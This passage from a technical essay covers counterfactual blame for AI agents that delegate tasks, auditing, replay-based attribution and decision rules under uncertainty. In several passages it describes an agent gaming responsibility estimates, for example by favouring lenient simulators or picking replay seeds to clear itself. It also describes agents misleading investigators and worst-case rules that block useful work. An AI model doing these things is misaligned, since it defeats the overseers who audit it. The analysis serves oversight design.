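The last step holds because models that agree on every experiment assign the same probability to any given experimental data. So the agent that began with equal odds on worlds A and B still had equal odds after a million tasks.

This failure to learn is harder to notice when the agent considers a richer set of models. Suppose it starts with a uniform distribution over all the ways of dividing tasks into the four kinds in the table for worlds A and B. It first estimates its expected but-for responsibility for delegating at 0.25, because each kind has the same average share of tasks. After half a million trials of each option, its estimate is 0.2 and hardly changes with further data, so the agent appears to have learned how responsible it would be.

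The agent has learned the two failure rates to within about 0.001, but its belief about responsibility is still spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.3, and more data will never narrow that range. It uses 0.2, the middle of the range, only because its starting distribution was uniform. If it had started certain that separate hidden factors decided the two results, it would have settled at 0.24, and with the Gumbel-max model it would have settled at 0.1.

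An agent can still have good reasons for its starting belief. If it knows that the other system is a slightly weaker copy of itself, it may reasonably expect both to fail at the same tasks, as in world A. If the two systems were trained very differently, failures that are closer to independent seem more plausible. But these reasons come from knowledge about how the systems work, not from trials. If the agent reported the full spread of its belief along with its estimate, its designers could at least see how little the trials had contributed.

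### Restricting the form of the equations

An agent can also narrow the range by assuming that its equations have a certain form, without knowing them exactly. In world A, for instance, if we measured U from 1 down to 0 instead of from 0 up to 1, the equations would look different, but every task would have the same pair of results.

Two models are exogenously isomorphic if a one-to-one relabelling of each variable's noise values that preserves their probabilities turns one model into the other. Such models agree on every counterfactual. No relabelling turns world A into world B, because a fifth of tasks end badly either way in world A and none do in world B. An assumption about the form of the equations is enough to determine every counterfactual if all models that satisfy it and fit the data are exogenously isomorphic to one another.

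Assumptions of this strength often involve bijective mechanisms. A mechanism is bijective if, once we know the causes, each value of the outcome corresponds to exactly one value of the noise. For example, suppose the outcome is how long a task takes. Anyone who knew the equation and saw how long a delegated task took could work out the noise, then calculate how long the agent would have taken to do the task itself.

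Bijective mechanisms alone are not enough, because high noise could mean a long time for one option and a short time for the other. We also have to assume that the outcome rises with the noise under every action. A task that would be among the slowest tenth if delegated would then also be among the slowest tenth if the agent did it. For continuous variables with a known causal order and no hidden common causes, this assumption determines every counterfactual. It is the same-rank assumption from the antipsychotic example, under which the drug harmed nobody. The assumption is less natural when an outcome has several parts and no obvious order, as with the patient's states in the sepsis simulation.

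Trials can show that the mechanism determining whether a delegated task ends badly is not bijective. Because there are only two possible results, a bijective mechanism can have only two noise values, so the failure rates for the two options would have to be equal or add up to 1. Failure rates of 0.3 and 0.2 meet neither condition.

Trials alone can't test whether tasks keep their rank by completion time, since any two distributions of times are compatible with ranks staying the same. An agent that records its inclinations before randomising has a partial test. If every task keeps its rank, the tasks the agent was inclined to delegate must have the same distribution of ranks whether the agent or the other system does them. If a quarter of them are among the slowest tenth of all tasks when the other system does them, but almost none are when the agent does, some tasks must have changed rank.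 If the rank distributions match, tasks could still be changing places within the group.

Neural causal models assume much less. They represent each equation with a neural network whose only inputs are the causes that the causal graph allows and random numbers. Large enough networks can imitate any equations over variables with finitely many values, so the graph is in effect the only assumption. Experiments can check much of the graph by showing which variables respond to which interventions.

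This is too little to determine the delegating agent's responsibility, and a designer can use such networks to find that out. The designer trains the networks twice on the same data, once to make the responsibility figure as high as the data allow and once to make it as low as they allow. If the results agree, that is evidence that the data and the graph determine the answer, but not proof, because training doesn't always find the extremes. For delegating, the results would be close to 0.3 and 0.1. Training the networks only once would give some figure between these two that depended on the networks' structure and starting weights.

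### What an auditor can infer from behaviour

An agent's estimate of its own blame therefore depends on its internal model, which an auditor may not be able to inspect. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer could infer about that model by watching the agent. They assume the agent chooses whatever its model predicts will bring the highest utility. They call an agent grounded if it correctly predicts the effects of its own decisions in the environment where the observer watches it.

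In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect a disease and how the results are associated with patients' blood pressure. Doctors want to use it on patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit everything the AI has learned.

| Chance of a good result for the new patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
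|---|---|---|
| Internal model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Internal model 2 | 80% | 40% |

The AI would choose treatment 1 if it had model 1 and treatment 0 if it had model 2, so the auditor can't predict its choice. From the data, the auditor can conclude only that the advantage the AI sees in treatment 1 is between −0.4 and +0.8. The range gets wider if the AI's predictions are only approximately right. But this is a rung-two gap, so the auditor could close it if the AI had also learned from experiments that fixed patients' blood pressure.

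Even with experiments, data don't determine the harm that an agent expects to do. Bellot and colleagues define a decision as harmful if it gives a bad result when a default decision would have given a good one. If the default is for the agent to do the task itself, the expected harm of delegating is the agent's expected but-for responsibility.

The paper's formula for the range of this harm, based on Tian and Pearl's bounds, gives 0.5 to 0.7 for delegating. That can't be right, because only 30 per cent of delegated tasks end badly. It is the range for the share of tasks that go well whether or not they are delegated. The paper's own definition of harm gives the same 0.1 to 0.3 as before.

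The auditor learns even less about one counterfactual test of fairness. The test is whether, according to the agent's model, someone would have done equally well as a member of a different group. The possible values of the difference always span a range of width 1 that includes zero, so the auditor can never conclude from the agent's behaviour that its model fails the test, or that it comes close to passing.

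For delegating, the auditor's range is the same as the agent's own, but it reflects a different uncertainty. The agent doesn't know how the two results are paired in the world, whereas the auditor doesn't know which pairing the agent's model uses. The agent may have a single figure, and the auditor could ask for it, but Bellot and colleagues warn that what a system says it would do may not match what it does.

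If the agent obeys a limit on its expected responsibility, the auditor has a better method. She can set the limit at 0 and raise it gradually until the agent starts to delegate. The limit at that point is the agent's estimate of its responsibility, just as the doctor's switching point revealed how common the disease was. Bellot and colleagues' results don't cover an agent with such a limit, because it doesn't simply maximise utility. They mention that their predictions would change for agents that never choose harmful actions, whatever the utility. If the agent starts to delegate at 0.1, the auditor knows that it treats its own failures as a subset of the other system's, but not whether it has any reason to.

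Suppose designers train an agent and its simulator together, rewarding accurate predictions and good results and subtracting a penalty for the expected responsibility that the simulator calculates. A simulator that pairs results as in world A is exactly as accurate as one that pairs them as in world B, but its penalty is smaller because it calculates a responsibility of 0.1 for delegating instead of 0.3. Training will therefore tend to favour the more lenient simulator, even if nobody intended this. Increasing the penalty to make the agent more careful would only strengthen this tendency, and no test of the simulator's predictions would detect it.

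The same problem arises if an agent can choose among several kinds of model and picks the one that leaves it the most freedom to act. Designers can prevent this by setting the form of the equations and not letting the penalty alter it. They can also calculate the penalty from the failure rates alone, for example by using the upper bound of 0.3, so that the pairing inside the simulator doesn't affect the penalty. An auditor who suspects leniency can replace the agent's simulator with others that predict equally well and see how much the agent's responsibility figure changes.

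## Software agents whose runs can be replayed

The delegating agent could not tell world A from world B because it never saw the same task done both ways. If the agent and the system it delegates to are both programs, and a task is a set of files, someone can give each program a copy of the files. Suppose the agent delegated 1,000 tasks, of which 300 ended badly, then did a copy of every task itself. In world A it would fail at 200 of those 300, and in world B it would succeed at all 300. A single task at which both programs failed would rule out world B.

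This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, which is about what observations and experiments determine while the noise stays hidden. Here the hidden number U is stored in the files, and the equations are programs that anyone with access can run. Raghavan and Bareinboim's obstacle, that a unit can pass through a mechanism only once, doesn't apply either, because an operator can restore a program's inputs exactly and rerun it.

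Agents built on language models add their own randomness. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampler picks one using random numbers that a seed determines. An operator who has the seed, the exact model version and the replies from outside tools can reproduce the run, then change one action and see what follows. Reusing a seed in a learned simulator showed nothing about the real system, but here the operator reruns the program itself, which is the real system.

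### Removing an agent and running again

In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose an architecture for investigating harm caused by a group of agents. It is not a working system, and they report no tests of it.

A record called a determinism capsule holds the seed, the sampling settings, fingerprints of the model versions and every tool reply. Because agents might try to mislead investigators, the recording happens outside the agents, at each point where they call a model, use a tool, send a message, write to memory or delegate. The entries are numbered so that gaps are visible. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour doesn't count as evidence of what caused that behaviour.

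After a harm, an investigator removes an agent or a group and reruns the rest, who receive nothing from the missing agents and may react to their absence. The effect of a group S is

v(S) = P(harm) − P(harm if everyone in S is absent),

with both probabilities taken over replays. A faithful replay nearly always reproduces the harm, so v(S) is in effect the probability that removing S would have averted it.

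If three agents each send a stolen file to a buyer, removing any one of them changes nothing, as with the two assassins. Sardianos and colleagues call it "attribution laundering" when someone spreads a harmful act over interchangeable agents in this way. They detect it with a number called the synergy residual:

ρ = [v(all agents) − sum of v for each agent alone] / v(all agents).

| What the three agents do | v for each alone | ρ |
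|---|---|---|
| One steals and sends the file, the others do nothing harmful | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| All three send the file | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Each does a step that the theft needs and no other agent can do | 1, 1, 1 | −2 |
| One steals the file and both others send it | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

The last row has the same residual as the first, although in the last row each sender hides the other's contribution. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied the residual for mixed cases like this. They also use the Shapley value to divide v(all agents) among the agents. This does distinguish the two rows, giving shares of 1, 0 and 0 in the first and 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 in the last.

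Under Halpern's modified definition of causation, an investigator can also hold other agents to what they actually did. If one agent sent the file and a second would have sent it only if the first had not, holding the second to its inaction makes the first a cause, as with Suzy's throw. Sardianos and colleagues report how many agents the investigator had to hold in place, which is one in this case. They don't convert this number into Chockler and Halpern's 1/(k+1), because k counts changes to what other agents did, and this test makes no such changes. If both agents had sent the file, the search would find no single cause. The investigator also has to stop the search at some size, so Sardianos and colleagues treat an empty result as "no cause found" within that limit and never as exoneration.

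### When the replay is only approximate

If exact replay fails, the investigator runs many replays with fresh random numbers and reports a 95 per cent interval. An agent counts as a cause only if the lower end of the interval is above a stated threshold.

These replays, though, measure how much the agent changes the probability of harm. If the harm occurs in 60 per cent of them with the agent present and 40 per cent without it, v is 0.2, a risk difference. Tian and Pearl's bounds then put the probability that removing the agent would have averted the actual harm between one third and 1, and running more replays does not narrow that range. Once the random numbers are lost, the investigator can only answer rung-two questions.

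A replay can differ from the original run if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then restored each one and let a fixed program continue. The restored states were byte-identical to the originals and the processes had the same seeds, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved state had left out how far the run had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. Five restored copies always matched one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the mistake. When they saved the position as well, all 24 states matched the original.

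They also sent requests to a model hosted by another company and repeated each one with the same seed. The replies differed in all four comparisons. A model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 of its replies. The hosted sample is tiny, but many deployed agents run on hosted models. Sardianos and colleagues say that investigators should withhold any causal claim where such a model may change without notice. They call the question of when replay is valid the largest gap in their design.

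### Finding the step that went wrong

Most research on failures in teams of language-model agents hasn't used replay. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 such teams. They define the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would have turned failure into success, which is a but-for test. Three experts applied this test by reading logs rather than replaying runs. The work took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. Language models' best accuracy against these labels was 53.5 per cent for the responsible agent and 14.2 per cent for the step.

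Results have since improved. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a language model's internal activations as the model read the logs. The network found the labelled step in 45 per cent of failures by automatically generated teams and 33 per cent of failures by a hand-built team, compared with at most 32 and 21 per cent for newer language models that judged the log one step at a time. The method reached 91 per cent on a benchmark in which researchers had planted the errors, but Jin and colleagues had trained it on other examples from the same benchmark, and planted errors may be easier to spot.

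Accuracy against labels can also mislead. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), on some test sets where agents typically fail by leaving something undone, always naming the last step as the cause was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time and beat every trained method in the comparison. On one set, a language model's accuracy rose from 41 to 85 per cent once the researchers told it that the labels treated the step where the agent gave up as decisive. Most of its errors had come from using a different definition of the cause.

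Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score a model's diagnosis of a failed run by testing the fix it proposes. They built a simulated back office for an online shop in which programs compute every tool reply, so the simulation can respond to actions that no agent took. The model reads the failed run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the state before that step, make the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. The score is the success rate of these runs minus the success rate when the agent repeats its original action at that step.

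The subtraction matters because agents sometimes recover by luck. Replays from a random step, with nothing corrected, succeeded 28 per cent of the time. *CausalFlow* (2026) gives a step full responsibility if at least one replacement leads to success. If each rerun had a 28 per cent chance of succeeding by luck, a harmless step tested with five replacements would get full responsibility 81 per cent of the time.

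On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 points, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a successful repair doesn't identify the cause, because a late correction can make a run succeed even though it went wrong much earlier.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step without needing a proposed correction. The method keeps everything before the step, redraws the step from the same model and runs forward many times. Redrawing a harmless early step also redraws the decisive later one, so the early step seems to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome. When a failure requires two steps together, the method uses Shapley values, which gave 0.44 and 0.45 in a test where the shares should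 have been equal. Shah validated the method only on artificial models with known answers.

### Replies that nobody recorded

A record of tool replies covers only the calls that an agent made. If investigators remove one agent and another reacts by opening a different file, the record has no reply to that call. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test of the hosted model, 52 of 56 regenerated calls had left the original path. Investigators can query the real tool, which may have changed, invent a reply, or stop the replay. This complicates the measure of Sardianos and colleagues, which lets the remaining agents do something new but takes the environment from the record.

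Some systems can't easily be restarted partway through a run. *DoVer* (2025) tests diagnoses by intervening in a run and continuing it, and reports that adding save points took considerable engineering work. Shah leaves out tools with real side effects.

Nobody can rerun people or outside companies. If a customer cancels after reading an agent's email, a perfect replay shows what other email the agent would have written, but not whether she would have cancelled after reading that one. The operator then has only the bounds from trials.

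### How the sampler affects the answer

Even when a run is entirely software, the seed alone may not determine what a language model would have written. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. To find out how it would have continued after "purple", they replace the word and generate the rest again. If they restarted from the same seed, the random numbers would be used for different tokens because the new input has a different length. They therefore store the state of the random-number generator for every token, so that each position gets its original numbers.

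The counterfactual text also depends on the sampler, the rule that turns the model's probabilities into tokens. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model specifies only the probabilities, and that different samplers can match them yet give different counterfactual text. Both teams use the Gumbel-max model, which Ravfogel and colleagues defend mainly by precedent in research on human choice, and Chatzi and colleagues defend because it tends to keep the new text close to the original. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this model always makes the token that actually appeared more probable in the counterfactual. If the agent's software used a different sampler, the Gumbel-max answer describes a different program from the one that ran.

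Suppose an agent approves a payment with probability 0.3 after a colleague's message and 0.2 without it. As in the learned simulator, the share of approvals that would not have happened without the message depends on whether the decision uses the same random number in both runs. If it does, and a low number means approval, the share is a third. If removing the message shifts the random sequence, so that the decision uses a different number, the share is 80 per cent. Removing a whole agent could shift the numbers for every later step unless each model call has its own seed.

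It is hard to see why the colleague's blame should depend on how the software assigns its random numbers. For a given program, whether this message led to this payment does have a definite answer, and a court might want it. But to judge the colleague's decision, it seems better to hold the task, the files and the tool replies fixed and average over the sampler's random numbers. The message then has a risk difference of 0.1, however the numbers are assigned. Anyone who still wants but-for responsibility has to specify how the random numbers under the two options are paired. When the options are separate programs with their own generators, the natural choice is to treat the numbers as independent. If the other system fails at a particular task in half its runs and the agent fails in a tenth of its own, the but-for responsibility for delegating that task is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

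### Using replay before the act

An agent can use replays to explain a past harm and to estimate its responsibility for its next decision. If 100 of the 1,000 copied tasks ended badly only when delegated, the estimate is 0.1, give or take 0.02, which is safely below the agent's limit of 0.15. Unlike the range from trials, this error shrinks as the agent copies more tasks. The estimate holds only if future tasks resemble the stored ones and someone can judge a copy's result as reliably as the real task's.

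For a self-contained task, the agent could even try both options on copies before committing to one. It would then have little reason to calculate blame, since it could hand in the better result.

A model may be better at diagnosing failures afterwards than at preventing them. Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs live, with one chance to replace an action before an irreversible step and without being told whether the run would fail. On the same 62 failures, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points when it diagnosed them afterwards and by 31 when it intervened live. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two conditions.

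Sardianos and colleagues suggest a live warning that needs no replay. If a harmful action is about to happen and the record shows no single agent it depends on, the system can hold the action until a human approves it. Systems with backups for reliability are also built so that no single agent is necessary, so the warning could go off constantly.

An agent that knows investigators will replay its runs may also try to influence the result. If its alternative action fails 20 per cent of the time and it can try ten seeds for the alternative run, it has an 89 per cent chance of finding one on which the alternative fails too. Picking that seed would make its but-for responsibility 0. Operators can prevent this by fixing the rule for choosing seeds before the agent acts and denying it access to the seeds.

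## Two treatments and an unknown rate of harm: choosing when blame is known only as a range

An agent that can't copy or replay its tasks knows its expected responsibility only as a range, but it still has to choose. Doctors are in a similar position when a trial shows how many patients a drug saves on balance but not how many it kills. Statisticians disagree about whether doctors should consider the number killed.

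### A drug that kills some of the men

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that they should. In their invented example, a trial tests a drug for a deadly disease. Among both men and women, 49 per cent survive with the drug and 21 per cent without it. A survey then follows patients who choose for themselves. In each sex, 70 per cent take the drug, and 70 per cent of those who avoid it survive. Among those who take it, 70 per cent of the men survive but only 27 per cent of the women.

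For men, the two studies together determine exactly what share the drug would save and what share it would kill. Men who chose the drug and lived make up 49 per cent of all men, and the trial shows that 49 per cent of all men would live if everyone took it, so the men who avoided the drug would all have died on it. Men who avoided it and lived make up 21 per cent of all men, the same share that would live if nobody took it, so the men who chose the drug would all have died without it. The same steps work for women.

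| Response to the drug | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Lives only with it | 49% | 28% |
| Lives only without it | 21% | 0% |
| Lives either way | 0% | 21% |
| Dies either way | 30% | 51% |

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, but that a man has serious cause for concern. They add that if doctors could find a marker for the men whom the drug would kill, 70 per cent of men could survive. This possibility could not have been seen from the trial alone, because the trial shows the same 28-point benefit for both sexes.

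Mueller and Pearl give a simpler argument for caring about individual responses. Suppose 10 per cent of patients die with a drug and 10 per cent without it, and the drug also relieves pain. If the drug doesn't affect anyone's survival, everybody would want it. If it saves 10 per cent and kills another 10 per cent, they expect patients with mild pain to refuse it.

In both versions, a patient who can't tell how he would respond has a 10 per cent chance of dying whether or not he takes the drug. If he cares only about survival and pain, he should take it. Refusing makes sense only if he thinks dying from the drug is worse than dying from the disease.

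### Counting the survivors

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided". They would give each patient the treatment with the higher chance of recovery, given everything known about that patient. Suppose a doctor who puts avoiding harm first treats only when the chance of saving the patient is more than three times the chance of killing him. For a man, the drug has a 49 per cent chance of saving him and a 21 per cent chance of killing him, so the doctor withholds it. If every doctor did this, 21 per cent of men would survive instead of 49 per cent. Dawid and Senn find it difficult to regard this as ethical.

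Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, explain why this happens in general. Giving extra weight to deaths that the treatment causes is equivalent to minimising deaths subject to additional limits, and adding limits can't reduce the minimum number of deaths. They also object that no one could check whether such a policy had met its goal, since no patient learns what would have happened on the other treatment.

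Dawid and Senn also doubt that real data would support the calculation about the men, which requires the trial and the survey to describe the same kind of people. They cite a large trial of arthritis drugs that had two parts with nearly identical protocols, yet patients taking lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two parts. A survey and a trial are likely to differ more than those two parts did.

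Others have attacked the extra weight on caused harm as irrational. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, discuss an example by the statisticians Gelman and Mikhaeil. A player of Russian roulette must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. He scores 1 if he picks the first gun and survives when the second would have killed him, but only ½ if he picks the second and survives when the first would have killed him. If the results of the two guns are independent, his expected scores are

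first gun: 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42

second gun: ½ × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42,

so he picks the more dangerous gun.

Koch and colleagues reply that giving extra weight to harm looks reasonable when the same numbers describe a bail hearing. Suppose that 5/6 of defendants would not be rearrested if the judge released them without bail, and 6/7 would not be if the judge demanded cash bail. Assuming independence again, bail would prevent a rearrest for 14 per cent of defendants and cause one for 12 per cent. A judge may think it worse for the state to do harm than to fail to prevent it, and so release defendants without bail. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided that the judge ranks whole situations, including what would have happened under the other options. Critics found violations because they considered only what actually happened.

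So an agent can limit the harm it causes and still be consistent, but that doesn't address Dawid and Senn's objection to the extra deaths.

### Asking the patient what he would choose

Mueller and Pearl's own example allows a choice that satisfies both sides. In their rejoinder, Sarvet and Stensrud point out that a doctor can record a man's inclination, just as the delegating agent could record its own. This inclination is the marker that Mueller and Pearl hoped for, and it was already in their survey. Men inclined to avoid the drug have a 70 per cent chance of surviving without it and no chance with it, while men inclined to take it have a 70 per cent chance with it and no chance without it. A doctor who compares survival rates within each group will therefore choose what each man would have chosen himself, and 70 per cent of men will survive.

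Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two kinds of analysis always agree on whether harm has been detected. With a trial alone, the lower bound on the share of people killed by the treatment is above zero exactly when the treatment raises the death rate. With a trial and a survey, it is above zero exactly when the treatment raises the death rate among people inclined to take it or among people inclined to avoid it. A lower bound above zero shows that the treatment kills some people, even when the exact share is unknown.

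The delegating agent is in the same position. Its lower bound of 0.1 shows that delegating spoils some tasks the agent would have done well, but not whether the harm is within the agent's responsibility limit of 0.15. The agent would need a lower bound above 0.15 to rule out delegating or an upper bound of at most 0.15 to allow it, so its range of 0.1 to 0.3 doesn't settle the choice.

### What a trial can rank

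An agent with only two options can often choose between them without knowing its level of responsibility under either. As with the drug in the first section, cases that would end badly either way cancel out when the agent compares the options, so delegating always carries 0.1 more expected responsibility than doing the task.

An agent that compared the two ranges separately could miss this, because 0.1 to 0.3 overlaps with 0 to 0.2. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* uses bounds on reward to discard options that can't be the best. An agent that did the same with separate bounds on blame would keep both options, although one is worse in every possible world.

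Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove a general theorem about when data can determine such a comparison. They consider losses that depend on how every option would have turned out, and they assume that the recorded choices were as good as random among similar cases. The data then determine the difference in expected loss between options, in every possible population, only if the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of one option. The loss may also include a term that is the same whichever option the agent picks, since that term cancels when the expected losses are subtracted.

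Weighing harm more heavily than benefit breaks this condition. If a death caused counts w times as much as a death prevented, the value of Mueller and Pearl's drug is

share saved − w × share killed = 0.28 − (w − 1) × share killed.

The unknown share killed drops out of the calculation only when w is 1. According to the trial, this share is between 0 and 0.21, so a doctor can be sure the drug is the better choice when w is below 1 + 0.28/0.21, or about 2.3. When w is higher, the answer depends on the share killed. When w is 3, the drug is worth 0.28 for women and −0.14 for men.

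### A third option

When there are more than two options and the agent judges them all against a fixed baseline, the data may not even determine how the options rank by blame. Suppose the agent can now delegate to either of two systems, an old one that fails at 30 per cent of tasks and a new one that fails at 25 per cent. The baseline is that the agent does the task itself, and it fails at 20 per cent of tasks. Its responsibility for delegating to a system is then that system's failure rate minus the share of tasks at which both the system and the agent would fail.

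| | Failure rate | Responsibility if only the old system shares the agent's failures | Responsibility if only the new system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.30 − 0 = 0.30 |
| New system | 0.25 | 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 |

Trials would give identical results in both cases. The new system fails less often in both, but in the first case the agent takes on two and a half times as much responsibility by using it. The unknown terms no longer cancel because each system has its own overlap with the agent. In general, the agent's responsibility under the old system minus its responsibility under the new one can be anything from −0.15 to 0.25.

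An agent that had to delegate and wanted to minimise its responsibility could not tell which system to use. Dawid and Senn would advise it to ignore the overlaps and pick the new system, which seems right if all that matters is whether the task gets done well.

Data can determine the average of some losses that depend on what would have happened under options not taken. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release, supervise or detain a defendant. The judge might count a loss for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. This loss depends only on the outcome under release, so data can determine its average. If the judge also counts crimes that supervision would have prevented among released defendants, the loss depends on two outcomes of the same case, and data can't determine its average. With three or more options, losses of the first kind can lead to choices that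 no loss based only on actual outcomes would produce.

A designer could use a penalty of this sort to stop an agent from bothering people. Asking a person to do a task is unnecessary whenever the agent would have done it well alone. Trials show that the agent does the task well alone 80 per cent of the time, so the expected penalty for an unnecessary request is known exactly.

### Four rules for one range

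Whether an agent needs to know the level of its responsibility or only the difference between its options depends on how its designers count blame. Suppose that delegating a task saves effort worth 0.22, on a scale where being responsible for one bad outcome is a loss of 1. If both options carry responsibility, each measured against the other, the agent should delegate, because 0.22 is more than the 0.1 difference in responsibility. If the agent counts as blameless when it does the task itself, it must compare 0.22 with its full responsibility for delegating, which could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3.

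A worst-case rule uses the top of the range and a best-case rule uses the bottom. A least-regret rule minimizes the most the agent could lose by choosing wrongly. If the agent delegates and the figure is 0.3, it loses 0.08 compared with doing the task. If it does the task and the figure is 0.1, it loses 0.12 compared with delegating. Under this rule, the agent therefore delegates. An averaging rule uses the mean of the agent's beliefs, which further trials will not change.

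| Rule | Figure for delegating | Saving worth 0.22, no limit | Limit of 0.15 on delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.10 | Delegate | Allowed |
| Average, 90 per cent confident of world A | 0.12 | Delegate | Allowed |
| Average, all values in the range equally likely | 0.20 | Delegate | Forbidden |
| Least regret | – | Delegate | – |
| Average, certain of independent draws | 0.24 | Do the task | Forbidden |
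| Worst case | 0.30 | Do the task | Forbidden |

The agent can lower its maximum regret from 0.08 to 0.048 per task by delegating 60 per cent of tasks, chosen at random. Its regret is then 0.048 per task whichever end of the range is true.

Sarvet and Stensrud see this variety of rules as a defect of the whole approach. The rules can give different recommendations however large the sample is, so an analyst must make a subjective choice among them that someone comparing failure rates doesn't face. Koch and colleagues accept that bounds can be too cautious to yield any recommendation, and that this often gets worse with more options. Sarvet and Stensrud's objection has force for a doctor, who could compare death rates instead. But a designer who has already decided to limit an agent's responsibility has to choose a rule, and does so by default if the agent's simulator supplies a single figure.

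A worst-case rule can forbid every option. If the limit of 0.15 applies to both treatments, the agent has to act as if it were in world B, where neither is allowed. This happens at any limit below 0.2.

If leaving the task undone counts as a bad outcome, declining is not safe, because it makes that outcome certain. This is the exceptional case in which trials determine responsibility exactly, and declining has a responsibility of 0.8 compared with doing the task. A better fallback would be to follow the ranking, under which the agent does the task itself.

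A worst-case limit can also make results worse. Suppose the other system failed at only 18 per cent of tasks and the agent at 20 per cent, and doing the task counted as blameless. Delegating could carry a responsibility of up to 0.18, so the agent would keep the work, and two more tasks in every hundred would end badly. Dawid and Senn make the same complaint about the men.

### An assumption about chance

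An assumption about how outcomes arise may narrow the range enough to settle the choice. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study models in which hidden factors don't fully determine an outcome. In these models, even someone who knew everything about a task could give only a probability that it would end badly, and the remaining randomness is independent across options. Watson and Beckers prove that these assumptions alone don't change the bounds.

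But it makes a new kind of assumption possible. One could assume that every task, whatever its hidden features, has at least some minimum chance of ending badly and the same minimum chance of ending well. For the delegating agent, their formula gives these ranges:

| Minimum chance for each task | Expected responsibility for delegating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 5% | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.18 to 0.26 |
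| 20% | 0.24 |

With a minimum of 10 per cent, even the lowest figure in the range is above the limit of 0.15, so the agent may not delegate. Assuming a minimum can never make delegating permissible under this limit, because a higher minimum narrows the range towards 0.24, the figure for independent draws. No minimum above 20 per cent fits an agent that fails at 20 per cent of tasks, so trials can refute a minimum that is too high, but they can't confirm a lower one. A minimum of 10 per cent seems a lot to assume if some of the tasks are very easy.

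### What more evidence is worth

The agent might instead spend resources on better evidence. In this example, delegating saves 0.22, doing the task counts as blameless, and the agent initially considers every value from 0.1 to 0.3 equally likely for the blame from delegating. Without further evidence, it uses the average, 0.20, so it delegates and expects to gain 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02 per task. If it knew the true blame, it would delegate only when that was below 0.22, and its expected gain would be 0.036. Knowing the true blame is worth the difference, 0.016 per task, or 16 over a thousand future tasks.

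| Evidence | Value per future task |
|---|---|
| Any number of further trials | 0 |
| One task copied and done both ways | 0.0013 |
| An engineer's answer, right 70 per cent of the time or less | 0 |
| An engineer's answer, right 80 per cent of the time | 0.005 |
| An engineer's answer, always right | 0.015 |
| The exact figure | 0.016 |

Further trials would not help the agent because it already knows the failure rates. Copying a single task can change its decision only if the agent fails at the task and the other system succeeds, which the agent expects one time in ten. That result raises the average figure from 0.20 to 0.233, which is more than delegating saves. Over a thousand future tasks, the copy would be worth about 1.3, so the agent should make it if doing so is less bad than being responsible for one bad outcome.

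The agent can ask the engineer whether the other system usually fails at the tasks the agent fails at. If it does, responsibility for delegating is below 0.2, and if not, it is above. A reliable answer is almost as useful as the exact figure, because the agent only needs to know which side of 0.22 the figure is on. But if the engineer is right no more than 70 per cent of the time, asking is pointless because the agent would delegate whatever the answer was.

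The agent could also ask its designers whether doing the task itself really counts as blameless, which no experiment could determine. If they say that both options carry responsibility, it should delegate without further evidence, since it then needs only the difference of 0.1.

How much the agent values evidence also depends on its decision rule. A least-regret agent could lose up to 0.08 per task by delegating, and exact knowledge would remove that loss. A worst-case agent would give up nothing to get evidence. It does the task itself because the figure might be 0.3. If it considers copying some tasks first, the worst case is that the copies show a figure of 0.3, and it would then do the task itself anyway. It would therefore never look for evidence that could lead it to delegate unless its designers told it to.
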